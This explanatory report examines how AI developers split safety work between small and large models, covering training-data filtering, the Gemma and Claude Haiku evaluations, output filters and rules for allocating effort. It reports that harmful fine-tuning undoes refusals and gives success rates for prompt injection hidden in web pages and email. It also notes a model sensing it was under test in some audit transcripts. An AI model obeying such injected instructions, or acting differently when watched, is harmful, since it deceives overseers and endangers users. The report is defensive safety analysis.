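The developer can also help without making the model's refusals more robust. Because a few safety examples can restore refusals, the developer could publish a small set with the model and recommend that people include them whenever they fine-tune it. In the study that compared Qwen and Gemma sizes, merging a tuned model with the original chat model consistently reduced the loss of safety at every size tested.

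Han and Takahashi tested a repair that needs even less computation. They compared the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and used the difference to make a small patch for any model in the same family. This took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. The patch raised the Llama models' safety by about 8.5 points, more than they had lost on average, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. On the Qwen models, the patch had a sharper tradeoff with over-refusal. It is meant for companies that want to repair a derivative, since an abuser would leave it off.

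A developer doesn't have to choose between the two halves of the dilemma, because they concern different people. It can train a small open model to respond well to ordinary users, check how well those responses survive harmless fine-tuning, and give app makers an easy way to restore them, instead of spending months hardening the model's refusals against people who can download an uncensored one.

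### Removing dangerous material before training

Another approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous information. The developer filters documents about subjects such as biological weapons out of the pretraining data. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals. If the model never learned the information, an attacker has to teach it to the model.

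In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material that could help with biological threats. The models trained on filtered data did little better than guessing on questions about those threats and were not noticeably worse in other subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. By comparison, Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples.

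O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model had a search tool. A skilled attacker could also find the documents that were filtered out and train on them for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2025 (2025)* describes filtering as a more robust way to prevent misuse of open-weight models, but considers safeguards for these models immature overall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* makes resistance to harmful fine-tuning a key research goal and lists filtering as one way to achieve it.

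Filtering also removes little of a dangerous skill that depends on general ability. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data for a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Filtering probably works better for biological weapons, where an attacker needs more specialized facts.

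Whether a small model needs filtering depends on how much dangerous material it would otherwise learn. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, and the unfiltered ones had learned enough of this material to differ noticeably from the filtered ones. Judging by its WMDP score, Llama 3.2 1B also seems to have some of this knowledge, but a 1-billion-parameter model may be too weak to turn it into useful instructions. An attacker willing to train on hundreds of millions of tokens would also get more from starting with a larger model.

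Filtering the training data takes too little computing to be a serious obstacle. In *Deep Ignorance*, it added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Filtering the same text takes the same amount of computing whatever the model's size, but training a smaller model takes less. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the share would therefore be about seven times as large, but still under 7%. A company that has already filtered the data for a large model can also reuse it for small ones with almost no extra computing.

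A small model distilled from an unfiltered teacher could learn some of the material that was filtered out of its own training data. It probably won't learn much of it if it copies the teacher's predictions only on filtered text. The risk is greater if the teacher writes new training text, which the developer would have to filter too.

Filtering training data also has an advantage over refusal training for small models, because it can reduce misuse without adding to over-refusal. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't need to refuse every alarming question about germs. A broad filter could still remove useful biology, and the model might make up answers on topics missing from its training data.

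If a model family includes a highly capable model, the developer should filter the shared data once and use it for every size. For a single 1-billion-parameter model, filtering out weapons material takes few resources but probably prevents very little harm. It doesn't reduce everyday harms, and filtering too broadly could even cause harm, since a model that had never read anything about suicide might not recognize that a user was talking about it.

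## How developers divide the effort, and which rules hold up

Google and Anthropic test both their small and large models for everyday harms. With the small ones, Anthropic saves effort mainly on expert tests of weapons-related ability. Google's policy is less clear because the company has described it in three different ways since 2024.

### Gemma from 2024 to 2026

When Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, it said it held them to "a higher bar" on risks of abuse than its closed models, because a developer has fewer ways to limit harm once the weights are public (Google, 2024). Many safety tools, such as filters on users' queries, depend on the company controlling access to the model. These Gemma models had only about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, so Google held them to a stricter standard than much larger Gemini models.

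In March 2025, Farabet and Warkentin described Google's approach to Gemma 3 as "tailoring testing intensity to model capabilities", and said that tests of stronger models often inform the assessment of weaker ones. But because Gemma 3 was better at science and mathematics than earlier Gemma models, Google ran extra tests of whether it could help someone make harmful substances. The tests indicated a low risk.

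According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the 2026 models undergo "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". In the same report, Google promises to keep its protections in proportion to the potential risks.

These statements could all be true. A developer can run the same tests on two models, require a lower failure rate from the one it can't withdraw after release, and add chemistry tests for whichever is good at chemistry. Google hasn't said whether it does this, and the Gemma 4 report doesn't repeat the promise of a stricter standard.

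Outsiders can't compare safety across Google's model sizes, because Google gives no safety figures by size and says only that policy violations were minimal in tests without filters. The E2B model could have broken the policies five times as often as the 31B model, and both rates might still count as minimal. Publishing the rates of violations and unjustified refusals for each size would resolve most of this uncertainty.

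The Gemma 3 model card describes "assurance evaluations" that Google staff outside the model team run before a release. The model team learns the main findings but never sees the prompts, so it can't train the model to pass the tests. The card covers every size from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, again without separate safety results for each one. It also says the safety tests used only English prompts, although Google advertises support for more than 140 languages.

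### Claude Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5

Anthropic has been much more open about where it does less testing. It gave Claude Haiku 4.5, its small model from October 2025, the standard tests for everyday harms, a shortened alignment assessment and a much shorter set of weapons tests.

Anthropic reports these results on everyday harms for Haiku 4.5, its predecessor and the larger Sonnet 4.5. The last two rows come from tests in which the model worked as a coding agent with extra safety instructions.

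| Test | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered safely | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4.26% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Malicious coding requests refused | 79.9% | 99.2% | 95.5% |
| Permitted security requests allowed | 66.6% | 87.7% | 100% |

Haiku 4.5 was about as safe as Sonnet 4.5 on ordinary requests, and over-refusal had almost disappeared since Haiku 3.5. The remaining gap was in security work, where Haiku 4.5 still refused about one in eight permitted requests.

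When testing Haiku 4.5 for weapons risks, Anthropic asked only whether it could rule out the need for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It used automated tests, without expert red-teaming, trials with human participants or government testers. It compared Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4, which it had already released under ASL-2. Haiku 4.5 scored slightly lower on a set of virology questions (0.32 against 0.36) and solved fewer hacking challenges (15 of 32 against 22). It solved 36.6% of a set of hard software problems, below the 50% that would have raised concern about autonomy.

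Haiku 4.5's results were less consistent on two long virology tasks, where it scored higher than Sonnet 4 on one (0.76 to 0.60) and lower on the other (0.17 to 0.58). Anthropic concluded that the model was not reliably good at designing genetic sequences and that the results as a whole justified ASL-2. That conclusion is reasonable, but a stricter company might have brought in experts after the first result.

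Haiku 4.5 wasn't a weak model for its time. Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* ranks it 16th of the 144 models the group was tracking at the model's release. Anthropic could test it lightly because the company had already tested stronger models of its own.

The alignment assessment of Haiku 4.5 looked for behavior such as deceiving users or helping with terrorism. Anthropic describes it as "somewhat lighter-weight" than for earlier models, because Haiku 4.5 did not advance the frontier. An automated auditor produced 830 transcripts, but researchers did not examine the model's internal activity. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, Anthropic calls the model its "safest model yet" by overall rate of misaligned behavior. But according to the system card, Haiku 4.5 showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in 9% of the transcripts, so Anthropic isn't confident about small differences between it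 and Sonnet 4.5. An assessment this light can catch a large problem but can't reliably rank two similar models.

A year later, Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 stronger protection but the same light testing. It assumes the model could help someone make a known weapon, and gives it the same chemical and biological safeguards as the larger Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic again used only automated weapons tests, because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier.

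Assuming that a model is dangerous and adding the safeguards saves effort on measuring the danger without reducing the protection. After that, an expensive trial is useful only if it might show that the model needs even stronger safeguards. Anthropic had already judged that more capable models did not reach its next threshold. The method works for a closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't assume the worst and rely on a filter.

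OpenAI has also put a model from its faster Instant line in a stricter class. The *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model that the company treats as High capability in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

### A release with very little safety tuning

Mistral, a French company, did far less with Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model it released in September 2023. On the model's page, Mistral called it a quick demonstration that the base model was easy to fine-tune. The company said the model had no moderation mechanisms and that it hoped to work with the community to add guardrails. In Microsoft's XSTest comparison, Mistral's 7B model refused only 4% of the unsafe prompts.

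Those reasons are good enough for a demonstration that programmers try out. They are much weaker when companies build products on the model, and Mistral could not control how people used it. An app maker who chose the model because it rarely refused would have had to do nearly all the safety work alone.

### Which costs a family can share

A company that already has a large model can add safety training to a small one quite cheaply. In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $2 million on safety data for a model family, then $50,000 per model on tuning and automated tests and $500,000 per model on expert red-teaming.

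The first model costs $2.55 million. Adding another size costs $50,000 if the experts test only the first model, and $550,000 if they test both. Skipping the safety tuning on one small model would save only $50,000, because the developer has already paid for the data. Dividing the cost of the data equally among five sizes would make each seem to cost $450,000 before any expert work.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found some evidence that shared data can produce much of the effect of post-training. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had finished only pretraining and gave them supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's usual mixture of examples, without later stages such as reinforcement learning. It then compared these models with the public versions.

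The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on tests of unsafe answers, over-refusal, ethical dilemmas and cheating on a programming task, and on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users. The team concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together account for most of Gemini's safety-related behavior.

A supervised dataset is easy to reuse on a model of another size, so this result is encouraging for small models. But Flash is small only by the standards of a frontier company, and the team warns against applying the result to other model families. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fine-tuning data from that of pretraining. *STAR-1* is better evidence for small models, since the same 1,000 safety examples worked on every size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

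Training several models on the same data also spreads the data's flaws to all of them. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait often does surprisingly little to remove it from the trained model. The traits studied include negative emotion, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test. A developer that uses one dataset for five model sizes therefore has to test all five for the same problems, and may not be able to fix them by deleting the obvious examples.

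Expert red-teaming is harder to share across models because the best jailbreaks often differ between them, so experts have to repeat the work on each one. They can at least reuse their best prompts by running them automatically on other models.

Developers can safely reuse more test results across two products when both use the same parameters. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 System Card* (2026) treats most of GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computing for each answer. OpenAI tests Pro separately where the extra computing could change the risk. Meta had weaker evidence when it applied the results of a large model's weapons tests to Llama 3.2, because the two models had different parameters.

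### Filters around the model

A developer can also put safety work into a separate program, an external filter. A classifier usually checks the user's request before it reaches the model, then checks the model's answer before the user sees it. If it detects something harmful, the app can block the answer, replace it or alert a person.

Llama Guard, Meta's filter, is a language model that labels a conversation as safe or unsafe and identifies the type of hazard. ShieldGemma 2, which Google released with Gemma 3, has 4 billion parameters and checks images for dangerous, sexual and violent content.

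Filters can make a big difference to a small model. Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5 on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. When the model operated a computer, 27.8% of the attacks succeeded without a filter and 7.6% with one. For Sonnet 4.5, the filter reduced the rate only from 22.0% to 17.4%, so the smaller model was safer with the filter. Anthropic reports only unfiltered results for other kinds of tool use, where outside testing had suggested that the filter would add little.

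A filter does nothing if the person running a downloaded model leaves it out. Building the filter into the model wouldn't solve this, because the same person can alter the model's parameters. A license can require the filter, but the developer rarely knows who is running the model and so can rarely enforce the requirement.

Filters are still useful for open models, because most app makers want their products to be safe. But filters can't be the only protection in an open release. This supports Google's original reason for a higher bar, and that reason applies to small open models as much as to large ones.

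### Five rules and four cases

A developer could turn these practices into a rule for all its models. There are five main candidates:

- **Equal effort:** every model gets the same safety work.
- **Proportional effort:** a model with half the capability gets half the work.
- **A capability cut-off:** models above a line get the full program, and models below it get little or none.
- **Effort set by deployment:** the work depends on who will use the model, how often and with what permissions.
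- **A common floor with triggers:** every model gets a minimum, and specific hazards lead to specific extra work.

Four different products make good test cases. In the first, an online shop fine-tunes a 270-million-parameter model to sort customer emails into "refund", "delivery" and "other". Gemma 3 270M would suit this task. It scores 28% on a science test with mostly four-option questions, barely better than guessing, but sorting emails is much easier. The shop's software ignores any output except those three labels, so even a successful jailbreak couldn't get harmful text to a customer.

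The second is a 4-billion-parameter open model in a talking toy for six-year-olds. The third is an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that a company distilled from a frontier model and released for anyone to download.

In the fourth case, a company uses a small closed model as an agent that reads web pages and email all day. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) lists that model's price as 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written, for inputs up to 100,000 tokens. A task that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs a quarter of a cent, so a million tasks cost $2,500.

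| Rule | Email classifier | Child's toy | Distilled 8B model | High-volume agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | Far too much work | Good start, but may lack tests for children | Good, if the full program includes weapons tests | Good start, but may overlook volume |
| Proportional effort | About right | Too little | Depends on the measure of capability | Too little |
| Capability cut-off | About right | Little or none | Missed by a size limit, perhaps caught by a test | Covers weapons but not careless actions |
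| Set by deployment | About right | Good, if the developer knows about the toy | Poor, because the uses are unknown | Good |
| Floor with triggers | A short check | Floor plus tests for children | Floor plus weapons and hacking tests | Floor plus agent tests and monitoring |

### Equal and proportional effort

A big advantage of equal effort is that it works even when a developer has misjudged a model's capability. The developer doesn't have to assign models to tiers, and can't avoid work by calling a powerful model "mini". Automated tests and shared data take so little extra work per model that the waste is often small.

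The rule fails for expert work. Giving the email classifier an uplift trial with hundreds of participants would be absurd. For the toy, a program designed for adults may do too little, because it may contain too few conversations that sound like a six-year-old's. Equal effort can also leave a small model less safe than a large one, if the small model needs more carefully chosen examples to learn when to refuse. An equal standard for results would make more sense than an equal budget, and Google's Gemma 4 statement would be more useful if it committed Google to that standard.

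Proportional effort follows most directly from the uplift argument. It also avoids a sudden jump in effort at a threshold, so a developer has less reason to stop just below it. It is a sensible rough way to divide experts' time between models that might help with weapons.

Capability has no single scale. Gemma 4 E2B scores about half as high as the 31B model on GPQA Diamond, but a twelfth as high on a set of hard command-line tasks. A developer who sets safety post-training effort in proportion to capability could justify giving E2B half as much as the 31B model, or a twelfth.

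The cost of measuring safety also doesn't shrink with the model. When a developer runs n test conversations and the model fails in a share p of them, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a developer allocates test conversations in proportion to model size and gives a 400-billion-parameter model 5,000, an 8-billion-parameter model gets 100. If both models fail 5% of their tests, the margin of error is 0.6 percentage points for the large model and 4.3 for the small one, so the small model's true failure rate could be below 1% or above 9%. The developer would know very little about the small model's safety, even though writing more conversations would cost the same for either model.

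### A capability cut-off

A cut-off suits work that is of little use unless a developer does all of it. An uplift trial run at half size might have too few participants to detect anything, so the developer has to decide whether to run one at all. Outsiders can also check a clear cut-off easily, and it spares students and hobbyists from a program designed for frontier companies. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons works much like this, since a model that crosses it gets the corresponding safeguards.

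Whether a rule covers the distilled model depends on how the rule sets its threshold. A limit of 10 billion parameters would exempt the model, and the legal compute thresholds probably would too. A threshold based on measured ability could include it, but only if someone tests it. The developer therefore has to test some models it expects to fall below the threshold, or it won't know which ones exceed it.

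The rule works poorly for the toy and the agent. A toy can talk to a child about sex without being able to help with a weapon. The agent could pass every weapons test and still follow instructions hidden in an email. Haiku 4.5 had the lower ASL-2 safeguards, yet on one benchmark, run without extra filters, attackers hijacked it within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time. The figure was 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% for the larger Opus 5.5.

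### Effort set by deployment

Harm happens when people use a model, so it makes sense to base safety post-training effort on how they use it. The same 4-billion-parameter model could be nearly harmless as an email sorter but a serious problem in a toy. Anthropic restricts its own chat service to adults and requires business customers who serve minors to add safeguards. It can enforce the safeguard requirement because those customers depend on its servers.

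This is also the only rule that depends directly on volume. If the agent reads a million pages a day and one in 10,000 contains hidden instructions, it faces 100 attacks a day. In one Anthropic test, an automated attacker succeeded in 58% of its attempts against Haiku 4.5 on coding tasks and in fewer than one in 1,000 against Haiku 5.5. At those rates, the older model would obey about 58 malicious pages a day and the newer one at most one every ten days. The researchers trained the attacker on earlier Claude models, which may exaggerate the difference, and real attackers would be more varied. Even so, the company running the agent would have a strong reason to pay for the extra safety work.

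The approach is much weaker for open models. The developer releasing the distilled 8-billion-parameter model doesn't know whether people will use it for homework, therapy or malware. It could plan for the most likely uses, and Google already lists chatbots among the intended uses of Gemma 3. But if an optimistic label reduced the safety work required, developers would be tempted to label every model "for research only".

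Like other app makers, the toymaker can do the safety work that depends on who its users are, but it may not be able to fix a model that has learned bad behavior.

### A common floor with triggers

The last rule combines parts of the others. For a model with several possible hazards,

effort = floor + the extra work for each hazard that applies

The floor would include the shared safety data, automated tests of harmful and harmless requests, and a few hundred conversations about self-harm and child safety. A developer that has already built these for a large model can run them on a small one at little cost. The triggers might look like this:

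| What triggers the work | Extra work |
|---|---|
| The model matches one that needed weapons or hacking tests, or learned from one | Test those abilities with refusals removed |
| The developer releases the weights | Repeat the safety tests after harmless fine-tuning |
| Children or vulnerable people are likely to use the product | Test long conversations, in every language the product supports |
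| The model can act through tools | Test prompt injection and unwanted actions on ordinary tasks |
| The model screens content for another system | Measure how much harmful content it misses |

Google tested Gemma 3 on harmful substances because the model had better science results. Farabet and Warkentin presented those tests as an exception to relying on results from stronger models, but developers could routinely use capability gains to trigger such tests.

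The rule works fairly well in all four cases. The email classifier needs only a short check because the original model's developer has already met the floor. If the shop later used the same model to detect suicidal messages, the last trigger would apply, because missing a message can do real harm even if a 270-million-parameter classifier can't write a dangerous one.

The toy's maker runs child-safety tests on top of what the model's developer has done. If the toy speaks Spanish, those tests have to be in Spanish, because Google tested the safety of Gemma 3 only in English. The distilled model's developer can meet the floor by training it on a small set of safety examples like the one in *STAR-1*. That model would also need the weapons and hacking tests under the first trigger, because its teacher was a frontier model. The agent's tests cover the actions it takes as well as the requests it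 refuses.

A list of triggers covers only the hazards that someone has thought of. Before the false tip to the Philadelphia police, few developers would have listed submitting a form on a public website as a trigger. Companies can add a trigger after each incident, but that doesn't help the first victim. Monitoring helps developers of closed models notice new kinds of failure and respond. Developers of open models have to rely more on a broad floor of safety training.

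Cheap trigger tests can also be wrong. Haiku 4.5 did better than its comparison model on one long virology task and much worse on another, so a rule would have to specify whether one high score is enough. Acting on a single high score will mean paying for some unnecessary expert work, while averaging the scores may miss a model that is unusually good at one dangerous task. The developer could instead follow a high score with a more realistic automated test, and bring in experts only if the model does well on both.

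The floor might also burden developers who have no large model to borrow from. A university group training a 1-billion-parameter model for a study may have no safety data to reuse and no clinician to check the model's answers about suicide. If every incident adds another test, a minimum that began as a week's work could take months. Large developers could help by publishing their safety data and basic tests, which would require little more than the time to prepare them. A group that releases only pretrained weights for research, with no chat version, could reasonably do less than one that offers its model as an assistant.
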